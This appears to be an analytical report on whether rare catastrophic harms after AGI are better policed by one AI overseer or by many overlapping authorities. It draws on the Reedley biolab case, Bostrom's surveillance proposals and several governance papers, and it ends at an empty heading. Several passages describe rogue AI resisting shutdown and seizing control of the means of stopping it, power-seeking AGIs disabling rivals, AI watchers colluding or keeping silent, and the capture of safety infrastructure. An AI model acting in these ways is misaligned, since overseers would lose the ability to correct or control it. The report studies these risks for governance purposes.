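# Many overlapping authorities or a single AI overseer: policing rare, severe harms after AGI

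## What is being compared, and which harms are at stake

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. With AGI, a few people or machines may be able to do enormous harm, and machines may also be able to watch for it. This report compares two broad ways to organise the watching. A single overseer is one AI system, or one institution acting through AI, with final authority to detect and stop prohibited acts everywhere. A polycentric order has many formally independent authorities that act under some shared rules, and often two or more of them may watch or act on the same conduct. The choice matters most for rare severe abuses, which are acts that few people attempt but that are catastrophic or morally atrocious if they succeed even once.

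### The Reedley laboratory

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a California town of 26,000, noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found laboratory freezers, about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, many unlabelled or labelled in code. She referred the matter to the county and the FBI. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab* (2023), local officials said that the FBI closed its inquiry about two months later, believing the site held no weapons of mass destruction. They also said that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, refused their phone call and later declined to test any samples. The operator had bought pathogens from accredited American laboratories, and had moved to Reedley from a similar illegal site in Fresno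 after a fire and a threat of eviction. Newsweek reported that the CDC "strongly disputes" the criticism.

Nobody has shown that anyone in Reedley was making a weapon, and the committee itself thought the identified pathogens were unlikely to cause mass casualties. The operator's trial in May 2026 ended in convictions for conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests and lying to regulators. None of the convictions concerned the pathogens, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). State officials were still clearing the building in November 2026, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

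If the freezers had held a pandemic agent and the operator had meant to release it, someone would have had to notice, decide that the work was forbidden, and go in. In the real case, a building inspector noticed by luck. Several agencies each held part of the power to decide, and each could assume that the problem was someone else's. Overlap also did some good, because the town could still get its own inspection warrant after the FBI's decision, and it did so in March 2023.

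### Three overseers and three plural orders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the term "singleton" for a world with one decision-making agency at the top. By his definition, this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. His examples include arrangements as different as a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine.

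A governing AI would set the rules and enforce them. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, likens an AI that provides for people and decides what to reward to a benevolent dictator. In a world government that polices through AI, people would still make the laws and judge cases. A narrow overseer would act only on a short list of prohibited acts and leave everything else to ordinary politics. Bostrom imagined something close to this, a machine that most inhabitants would hardly notice, acting as a "subtle enforcer" of background conditions. The obvious worry is that a machine powerful enough to stop any state from building a pandemic agent could also do a great deal that is not on the list, so only its design and motives would keep it narrow.

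The most familiar plural arrangement is separate states with treaties. In nested authorities, smaller jurisdictions sit inside larger ones, and the larger can step in if the smaller fails to uphold a shared set of minimum rules. A newer proposal has many AIs check one another. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) states the principle behind it: "no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself." *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts one AGI that controls everything with a more or less stable balance among many. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI could first emerge from a network of specialised agents. There may then be no single machine to put in charge.

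Applied to the laboratory, the six versions look roughly like this.

| Arrangement | Who notices | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing AI | The AI | The AI | Machines under its command |
| World government using AI | AI monitors | Human officials and courts | The world government's police |
| Narrow overseer | The AI, looking only for listed acts | The AI, applying the list | The AI |
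| States with treaties | The host state, or foreign inspectors it has admitted | The host state, then the other parties | The host state; others by sanctions or force |
| Nested authorities | Town, nation or world body, whichever looks first | The smallest competent body, then a larger one | The same bodies in the same order |
| Many AIs checking one another | Any AI with access | Several AIs and the people they answer to | Whoever controls the site |

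The narrow overseer and the nested order can be very similar, since both need somebody to enforce the minimum rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organisations, distinguishes a federated arrangement, in which a common agreement binds every participant, from open environments with no central authority, where the only common minimum rules are those the shared infrastructure enforces. A nested order differs from an overseer in that some other body can check, overrule or replace the one at the top.

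### Where the word "polycentric" comes from

In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom traced the term to Michael Polanyi's *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Polanyi contrasted a directed order, in which superiors command subordinates, with a spontaneous order, in which many independent elements adjust to each other within a general system of rules.

The word "polycentric" entered the study of government through Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. Reformers at the time saw the many counties, municipalities and special districts of American cities as "organized chaos" and wanted to replace them with one large metropolitan government, nicknamed Gargantua. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that many centres of decision might still work as a system if they competed, made contracts and had some way to settle conflicts. Los Angeles County,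 for example, sold police protection to small cities in units of one patrol car on continuous duty. They wrote that "no a priori judgment can be made" about the adequacy of such a system compared with a single jurisdiction.

It is hard to use polycentric theory to rule out a global authority, because one of the theory's tests is that an authority's boundaries must include the events it is supposed to control. Pasadena could not clear its own smog because the polluted air covered much of southern California, so county districts took on the job, and the state government then took a growing part in it. A contagious pathogen can cross every border on Earth. By this test, there is a case for some global body against pandemics, though not for one in charge of everything else.

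By 1972 Vincent Ostrom had conceded that the earlier article neglected the shared rules that hold a plural system together. He also distinguished monocentric from polycentric systems more sharply, by whether a single office holds the ultimate monopoly of legitimate force. He allowed that a mostly polycentric system could contain monocentric parts. His later essay *The Eclipse of Federalism* gives a reason to avoid the monopoly. If Thomas Hobbes was right that a unitary sovereign is the source of law and stands above it, the law cannot hold that sovereign to account.

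Elinor Ostrom extended the idea from cities to shared resources. She began by studying water users in California who were pumping a coastal groundwater basin so hard that seawater was seeping in. After studies of metropolitan police, she and her colleagues examined fisheries, forests and irrigation systems around the world, and she received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009. Communities that managed a resource well tended to monitor its use and punish violations lightly at first, then more severely if they continued. This is good evidence that order does not always need a single authority. But overfishing builds up slowly and neighbours can often see it, so a community can survive many first offences while it learns. Starting with light penalties would make no sense for causing a pandemic, because the first offence could kill many people.

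AI researchers have since used the word "polycentric" too. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) let groups of 30 AI agents found, join and leave centres of authority, and counted a period as polycentric when at least two centres of workable size existed at the same time.

### Four harms

Mass-casualty weapons are the usual example of a rare, severe harm. The offender may be a small group, the preparation can look like ordinary laboratory work, and the deaths can't be reversed. In a crude attack in 1984, members of the Rajneeshee movement sickened more than 700 people in Oregon with salmonella bought from an American laboratory. AGI could put worse weapons within reach. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect advanced AI to speed up innovation, including the kind that makes means of global destruction widely available.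 Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is based on the same fear, and holds that some technologies would bring devastation unless policing became far stronger.

A rogue AI is a system that pursues ends its makers and the law forbid, and that resists attempts to stop it. It may be as capable as the systems policing it, or be one of them. It may also have no single location. Bostrom and Shulman note that an organisation of selfless agents with the same goals could spread across many countries and survive whatever any one state did to it. That counts against an order in which each state guards only its own territory, but it doesn't show that a single overseer would be safer, because the overseer might itself go rogue. A rogue AI might be stoppable early on, but not after it had taken control of the means of stopping it.

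Illegal seizures of power differ in that the offenders usually start inside the state. They may prepare in secret, but the coup itself is often visible, and it is hard to stop because the people who should stop it have joined it or obey it. Coups have often failed because soldiers refused to take part, but machines might not refuse. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want autonomous security forces to exist only under the joint control of several groups in society. They also point out that exact copies of a loyal enforcer could preserve a tyranny as well as a constitution, which would make a successful coup much harder to undo than earlier ones.

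The hardest harm to detect is cruelty to digital minds, which is a harm only if such minds can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman think the right computations could produce consciousness in a machine, but they find it unclear whether present AI is conscious to any degree. If future systems are conscious, their owners could create, imprison and mistreat them inside a private computer, with no witnesses and no body to find. An AI might even do this within its own thoughts, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". Copying a program would multiply the victims, since Bostrom and Shulman think two runs of it contain twice the experience of one. Stopping the program would not undo the suffering that had already happened. Protecting digital minds would require some monitoring of privately owned computers, and so an enforcer with access to almost everything.

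### What AGI would change

Researchers disagree about where AGI begins. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define it as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to both definitions, arguing partly that human cognition is not really general. For policing, the exact threshold matters less than the price of skilled work, which would fall for both offenders and those watching them.

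Monitoring becomes cheap mainly because a machine can read everything without getting tired. It might also become less intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that searches all of a private computer, reports only whether a crime is under way, and then deletes its memory of the search. Its code could be public so that anyone could verify how it works. They admit that cryptography might make other things easier to hide.

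Easy access to expertise would have helped the officer in Reedley, who recognised "HIV" on some labels but did not understand others. An AGI could have given her a virologist's opinion immediately, but it could also have given one to the people in the laboratory.

A state that had one honest and competent AI inspector could make a million copies of it, all with the same motives, and could predict their behaviour from a mass of past data. But exact copies also share weaknesses. An attacker could experiment on one until it found a flaw, then use that flaw against all the rest. This is as much a problem for many overlapping authorities as for a single overseer, because a hundred independent authorities that all run the same model may all have the same blind spot.

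Attacks would also come faster. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars and revolutions kept their historical frequency but ran on digital time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live out an ordinary human lifespan. Enforcers that must meet before acting would be at a disadvantage. Rival powers might avoid this delay by jointly building a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement without further talks, but the arrangement fails if one side can hide a flaw in the bot that the other cannot detect.

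### How to judge an enforcer

This report compares the arrangements on four measures. A miss is a prohibited act that the watchers fail to detect or stop. Misses are hard to count even afterwards. Unless someone tests the vials, for example, nobody can say for certain whether the FBI was right to close its inquiry.

A false alarm is enforcement against someone who did nothing prohibited. *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid* (Silva, 2026) reports that in July 2026 federal agents and hazardous-materials crews went to the home of a young graduate doing independent cancer research, the second such response that year. The family's lawyer called it a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. If that is right, the case was a false alarm. An enforcer that responds to weaker signals will usually miss fewer violations but raid more innocent people.

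Abuse by the enforcer includes capture, when an authority comes to serve its own interests or those of the people it should police. *All Watched Over* acknowledges that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy years and real terrorists when the National Security Agency built its surveillance programmes, but judges that these threats did not justify the loss of liberty. Plural systems can also be captured. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that someone who took control of the shared infrastructure of a network of AI agents could disable its safety mechanisms or turn them into weapons.

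The remaining measure is error correction, meaning how well a society can find and reverse mistaken rules or judgements and remove bad office-holders. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, but he warns that a bad one would be hard to correct. When one state goes bad, some of its people may leave, other states may overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies remain as models for reform. A bad singleton has none of these remedies. In Bostrom's words, "All the eggs are in one basket." The result could be lock-in, a situation that is practically impossible to reverse. He adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies within itself to reduce this risk.

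Most evidence about enforcement comes from common offences, for which a good average is a sensible goal. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren wrote that eliminating all fire losses would probably cost far more than it was worth, and they took the same view of police work. A city can live with some burglaries, but even an excellent average is not good enough for engineered pandemics. If each attempt has a chance *m* of getting past enforcement, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*. An enforcer that stops 99% of attempts has about a 63% chance of letting at least one through in 100 attempts. To bring that chance below 10%, it must stop about 99.9%.

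Demonstrating such a rate from experience is harder still. An enforcer would have to stop about 3,000 attempts in a row before we could be 95% confident that it stops 99.9% of them, and there is no record of 3,000 attempted pandemics. Pooling them with ordinary crimes does not help, because a force that solves a million thefts and misses one pandemic still has a nearly perfect record. Evidence from ordinary policing is most useful when it reveals a cause of failure that would also operate in the rare case, such as an agency assuming that another agency is looking.

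## Scenario arguments for a single overseer, and the replies

The best-known argument for near-perfect enforcement starts from a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019). The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb based on it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough.

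He expects that secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have found the same method, and that a ban on the ingredients would have come too late because glass was already everywhere. Hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city, out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where no ball can be put back because an invention cannot be undone. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the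 death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking laws, even those that more than 99% of people support. No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom distinguishes four ways such a world could be vulnerable.

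| Type | Who does the damage | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups, because mass destruction has become easy | Bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops people before they act, in every state |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, with strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Binding coordination between states |
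| 2b | Very many people, each doing slight damage for private gain | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Coordination between states, with ordinary penalties afterwards |
| 0 | Nobody on purpose, because the technology has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before anyone uses it |

An engineered pandemic is a clear case of Type 1. The other harms in this report fit less well. Cruelty to digital minds could be atrocious without devastating civilisation, so the hypothesis gives no reason to police it. A coup also fits poorly, because Bostrom mostly treats the state as the police, though he mentions in a footnote rulers who kill much of their own population once a centralised AI police force can suppress any revolt.

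The case for drastic policing depends on ruling out milder remedies. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though Bostrom favours avoiding particular lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium. Censorship works only until somebody rediscovers the secret. Controls on materials work for plutonium but not for something as common as glass.

Deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught or killed. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He guesses that persuading half of them to give up would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and in the worst cases a single remaining attacker is enough to cause the catastrophe.

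That leaves two gaps. Within each state, the police would have to stop almost every attempt at mass destruction, including those by people whom no punishment deters. Between states, there would have to be some way to get governments to cooperate, even those with strong reasons to refuse.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what closing the domestic gap might involve, Bostrom imagines that everybody wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI interprets the video and sound in real time. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, or send a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation requires them, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse.

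He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. Recent prices suggest that the analysis, at least, will soon be cheap enough. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimates that AI could process one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for $30 billion a year, or about $300 per camera. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union puts the cost of analyzing streamed video at roughly 10 cents an hour, or nearly $900 for a year of continuous footage. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI capability to keep falling tenfold each year, and one such fall would bring both figures under $140. Neither figure includes the necklaces, the data links or the officers.

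The harm from false alarms could be much greater. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If 8,000 people were plotting, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. He suggests that making only people on a long list of suspects wear the tags might replace some of this imprisonment.

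He also argues against waiting for the danger to appear, because a working system would take years to build and the warning might be a blog post explaining how to misuse a laboratory result from the previous week. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible.

A necklace camera would miss some of the offenders that matter most after AGI. It can film what a person types, but it can't detect a rogue AI that has no human user, or cruelty inside a data centre, so the monitoring would also have to cover computers.

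### Complete coverage and unity of command

If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom writes, "It would be unacceptable if even a single state fails" to set up the necessary controls. A country that refused because its constitution protected privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it governed itself well otherwise, because offenders could move there.

Arithmetic supports his argument. If each of 195 states independently had a 1% chance of leaving such a gap, the chance of at least one gap would be about 86%.

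This is a strong argument for complete coverage, where some competent authority watches every place the crime could happen and acts on what it finds, but not yet for unity of command, where one body has the final say. A world government would also need local offices, and if each of 195 offices had a 1% chance of being corrupt or incompetent, the chance that at least one was would be the same 86%. Either system would benefit from a second body that can look where the first has failed, provided it doesn't fail for the same reason.

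Bostrom's own proposals often divide authority. States do the policing. In one variant of the Panopticon, the AI sends an anonymised video to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see the original only if at least ten vote to investigate. He also discusses "structured transparency", in which the surveillance system runs only if several independent parties permit it. For global governance, his argument allows either powerful multilateral institutions or one dominant superpower.

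The case for a single overseer needs a further premise, which might be that somebody must be able to compel a state that refuses to comply. An alliance could compel a small state, but it would find it harder to compel its strongest member, which might be the one building the weapon. Making that member the overseer does not solve the problem, because its laboratories would then be the only ones that nobody else could inspect.

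Another possible argument for a single overseer is speed. With only hours of warning, a committee of governments may still be arguing when a pathogen is released. A system of overlapping authorities could instead let any one of them act at once and justify itself later. But this would produce more false alarms, and a nuclear-armed state might treat a foreign raid on its laboratory as an act of war.

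The premise would therefore have to be something like the claim that independent authorities would obstruct one another, or leave the work to each other, so often that they would miss more harms than a single overseer would through its own errors and crimes. This is a claim about how institutions behave, and the story about glass and batteries can't establish it. The closest Bostrom comes to evidence is the Cold War, when the superpowers built up 70,000 warheads without agreeing to get rid of them, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. He also mentions the Montreal Protocol, through which separate states successfully dealt with the destruction of the ozone layer.

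Bostrom offers no verdict on whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be good overall, and he says almost nothing about their dangers because he thinks they are well known. He grants that a world government would be a single point of failure, the same danger he saw in a singleton. His argument supports only a power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns and to settle disputes between states that could end in devastation, so it supports a narrow overseer at most, and not an AI that decides how people should live.

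### Is the world really vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. Many people in the technology industry say they are, but he has yet to see a data series that shows it for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of weapon lethality. The index rises very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

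But a flat trend is only weak evidence about an invention that nobody has made yet. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, declared "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. AGI also weakens Sandberg's point because it could provide the expertise of a large support team, although it could not provide the plutonium as easily.

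Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. He worries that extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". For each unlikely catastrophe that stronger government would prevent, one can imagine another that it would cause, and it is very hard to weigh the two against each other. He accepts that Bostrom may look for benefits that others have overlooked, but thinks somebody should search just as hard for overlooked costs. The best response is probably to prefer measures that do well in both kinds of scenario, such as closer monitoring of dangerous laboratories, but this does not favour an overseer with authority over everything.

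Nielsen describes a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under today's weak governance. Experiments can't decide between the two hypotheses in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies. An invention's danger also depends on its surroundings. For example, fire is much less of a threat to a city with fire engines and building codes. Nielsen long assumed the world was friendly but now takes the alternative seriously, partly because the last century of science produced dangers that hardly anyone had suspected.

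### Would an overseer make it safer?

Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that even in a vulnerable world, faster invention could be safer than control. Most dangers have possible antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could defeat a bioterrorist without surveillance of laboratories. If every dangerous technology has a matching antidote, then developing many technologies at once raises the chance of getting the antidote in time, and developing them faster shortens the wait.

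This works only if the antidote can arrive before the damage is done. Speeding up research so that a vaccine comes one year after the pathogen instead of ten is a great improvement, but it is no help to people who die in the first month. Tabarrok's own figures also show how little comfort past safety offers. He reckons that humanity has made at least 500 million inventions without a disaster of this kind, which suggests that the risk per invention is tiny. But if the number of inventions grew to 3 billion a year by about 2200, a risk small enough to fit that record could still leave only a 12% chance of getting through a single year. (He adds that people who had reached 2200 safely would have reason to think the true risk was lower.)

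His case against the overseer itself is stronger. To stop every dangerous project for centuries, a global surveillance state would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, to hold back any technology that might strengthen its rivals, and to develop the most destructive weapons for itself. He points out that governments have killed their own people on an enormous scale, and that a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Many states could tax pollution but subsidise fossil fuels instead.

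A defender of Bostrom can reply that this describes a world government with general powers, while Bostrom's argument requires only a short list of prohibited acts. Tabarrok himself thinks that more moderate international policing, like the present restraints on nuclear weapons, could bring some easy gains. But the reply doesn't fully meet the objection, because an enforcer with a short list still has to be stronger than any state it might need to stop, and so has the same reasons to protect its position. An outside body able to replace it would weaken those reasons, but unity of command rules that out.

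The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the apocalyptic residual, so creeping surveillance could produce more attackers, and then more surveillance. The mechanism is plausible, but he illustrates it with a fictional character and doesn't count real attackers. Bostrom's estimate about halving the residual also suggests that the effect is limited, because by the same reasoning doubling it would raise the risk only modestly. Ćirković would rather map future technologies in advance, so that researchers could identify the "black balls", the technologies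 that would devastate civilisation, and avoid developing them. He still defends Bostrom against some critics, and accepts that in an unlucky enough world something like the Panopticon might be necessary.

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could be designed to protect liberty. His goal, "provably beneficial surveillance", is a system with very strong guarantees, some mathematical, that it will detect catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free and private as they are now. He thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, which would favour a single watcher. Yet the improvements he recommends all come from plural systems. Existing surveillance agencies have little outside oversight, rarely share the work among people with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because designers have hardly tried the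 obvious safeguards.

He is also surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the National Security Agency seem to have done with so much information, compared with the East German Stasi. The observation is fair, but these organisations operate in countries with courts, elections and a free press, and Apple cannot arrest anybody. Their record is weak evidence of how a watcher without such limits would behave. Bostrom raises a related doubt about his own safeguards. A well-meant system might have flaws that appear only after years of normal use, or others might copy it without the protections.

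### An overseer that nobody planned

All of this assumes that people will choose whether to have an overseer, but Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how one could arise without that choice. The first project to build AGI has to decide what its systems will obey, and the most obvious answer is the project's governing board. If AGI then improves itself quickly into superintelligence, the board controls something far more capable than anything its rivals have. The project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It alone would decide whether to share this power, and its board would in effect be a world government.

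Much depends on how far behind the next project is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, model this in a draft on what they call the polarity problem. They assume that AGIs seek power, and that the first one will try to disable any later rival permanently. Let *A* be the time it needs to prepare an attack, *D* the time the second needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the second's delay in getting started. The first AGI ends up alone if

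*A* < *L* + *D*.

The time each system takes to reach the necessary ability cancels out if it is the same for both. With typical values of 6 for *A*, 3 for *D* and 60 for *L*, all in the same unit of time, a single winner is almost certain. If *A* is 30 and *L* is 15, the chance of one falls to about 0.3%. So a head start of a few months could produce a single overseer, whether or not having one is a good idea. Such a winner would not necessarily be a good enforcer. In the paper's example, only one AGI in ten has values aligned with humanity's, so a lone survivor has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned.

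In its note, Forethought instead assumes that people manage to align the AGI, and asks who should control it. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. But if a company did become one, its chief executive might be a dictator. A single national government could also turn authoritarian. Forethought therefore prefers a project run by several democratic governments, so that if one turns authoritarian, the others can resist.

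The note does not recommend including every country. Washington would be unlikely to accept that, and the note attributes most of the benefit to moving away from one-person rule. Going from one person in charge to 100 million people with a say is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, and including all 8 billion adds about two more. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project.

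The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. Forethought argues that nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and that people could do it better later with the help of advanced AI. Each country's share of the votes would be fixed, so that no country could win control by creating millions of digital citizens, and weighted so that small states did not get far more power per person than large ones. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises that nobody would violate their sovereignty, partly to discourage them from attacking it.

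The note presents these as weakly held conclusions that follow only from taking the world-government scenario seriously and leave out many other considerations. It also acknowledges that a multilateral project, while less likely to become a dictatorship, is more likely to become a world government. Other countries might restrain a single nation's project by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips, but a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain.

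The time limit has a similar weakness. Forethought's precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim rules that its members later renegotiated. But Intelsat had no army it could use to resist the change. A board that had disarmed every other power could ignore its own expiry date unless the member governments had kept a separate way to enforce it, such as the ability to shut down the project's computers.

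## Scenario arguments for plural enforcement, and the objections

People who favour plural enforcement would prefer that no project get far enough ahead to disarm the others, but they have to explain who does the policing. Suppose that after AGI someone rents a warehouse and starts making a pandemic pathogen. Somebody has to notice, show others evidence they can trust, and raid the warehouse. Somebody else has to be able to stop the raiders if the warehouse turns out to be harmless or if the raiders refuse to leave.

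### Watchers that distrust one another

*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024) updates a book that Duettmann wrote with Mark Miller and Christine Peterson about how people could cooperate as dangerous technology gets cheaper. Its chapter on weapons, the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, describes two traps. One is "small kills all", in which a few people become able to destroy civilisation. The other is a world government that is set up to prevent this but destroys civilisation itself. The more power an office carries, the harder ruthless people will compete for it, and criminals can extort even an honest official. Setting up a world government is also dangerous, because a nuclear power that saw it coming might attack first.

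The chapter's alternative is a "multipolar active shield". Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book on nanotechnology, introduced active shields as automatic defences against dangerous technology. In the multipolar version, many parties own the machines, which monitor each other as well as the public.

Enforcement in the warehouse case would work roughly as follows. Sensors record the use of sensitive equipment in encrypted form. Software searches the recordings without decrypting them and alerts a human only if a recording meets criteria that everyone agreed on beforehand, as a sniffer dog reacts to explosives and ignores the rest of the bag. If the software finds a pathogen, robots with cameras enter the building under published rules. If one party sends its robots into a harmless building, the other parties combine their forces against that party.

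Some face-recognition systems can already report whether a suspect appears in an encrypted image and nothing else. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more, might let the watchers prove they had followed the agreed criteria.

But the mutual checking works better for force than for information. Other parties can see a robot break down a door, but, as the Foresight Institute concedes, they can't see a watcher passing on what it has learned, and the encryption that protects everyone's privacy makes such a leak harder to find. The chapter compares the checking to a blockchain, in which many computers keep the same record so that no single one can corrupt it. Those computers can confirm that a payment followed the rules by repeating the calculation, but nobody can repeat a raid to find out whether the freezer really held a pathogen. The sensors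 that reported the pathogen may also have belonged to an enemy.

Governments may not choose the restrained version anyway. William Binney, a senior official at the National Security Agency, worked on a prototype called ThinThread that would decrypt a person's data only after a judge had found probable cause. The agency dropped it and eventually used a system without those protections. Any state able to deploy a restrained shield could also deploy an unrestrained one, and rivals who feared this might strike first. The Foresight Institute writes that it has "no simple answer" to the danger of a first strike.

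### Rewards for informing

The science-fiction writer David Brin relies more on informers than on sensors. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) proposes giving the most capable AIs separate identities so that they can be rivals, and rewarding them with memory and processing power for exposing one another's faults. An AI that grew large and behaved well could reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, which would keep the competition fair. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he likens the identity to a driving licence. He prefers this mutual accountability to rule by a central agency or by "mollusk-slow human laws".

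AI informers have an advantage over cameras. If plotters ask an AI to help design a pathogen or join a coup, it learns of the plan long before anything looks suspicious from outside.

The rewards could easily go wrong, though. An AI that earned something for each exposure would do best by looking for common faults that are easy to prove. A prize large enough to make it search for one plot in a million would also encourage a lot of fabricated evidence. Plotters who plan to seize a country can also promise AIs a share of it, which is worth more than any amount of memory. AIs might even stay silent without making a bargain. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating.

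Brin accepts that such competition needs rules and referees, and that some AIs will cheat. His models are markets, democracy, science, courts and sport, where he thinks rivalry under rules has worked imperfectly but better than any other method. The losers in these contests usually survive to complain and the rules can improve, but a pandemic might not leave that opportunity. Somebody also has to own the memory and decide which AI has earned it, and that referee would have a lot of power.

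### Who holds the switch?

*Distributional AGI Safety* describes the referees in more detail, in a market where AI agents work for one another. Each agent has a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and a ledger records its decisions so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Several independent bodies may investigate and intervene. Automatic circuit breakers slow down suspicious agents or, at the extreme, pause all but essential activity. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

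A bond may deter a careless contractor, but it does little to deter someone who wants to cause a pandemic and doesn't care about money. The ledger can show that nobody has changed an entry, but not that the entry was true. A rogue AI running on stolen computers might never register. The paper therefore calls for international agreements that leave no safe haven, meaning a jurisdiction that cannot or will not police an act, and it accepts that some of the enforcement machinery must be central. This makes the design closer to a nested order than to a world without a centre. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) also depends on existing liberal-democratic institutions for its checks among people, states, businesses and AI.

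Member states, rather than the central body, could control the off-switch. Suppose an international organisation keeps most of the world's advanced chips in a few remote sites, and any 30% of its member states can switch a site off. A dangerous project then continues only if more than 70% of the members refuse to act. The organisation can't block a shutdown, because the switches work without its consent. As a last resort, a powerful member could bomb the site.

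The low threshold makes it hard to shield a guilty project, but it also lets 30% of the members shut down an innocent one because they envy its success. The switches would be of little use if better algorithms let a dangerous AI run on a few ordinary computers. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could also start a nuclear war.

### More than one attempt

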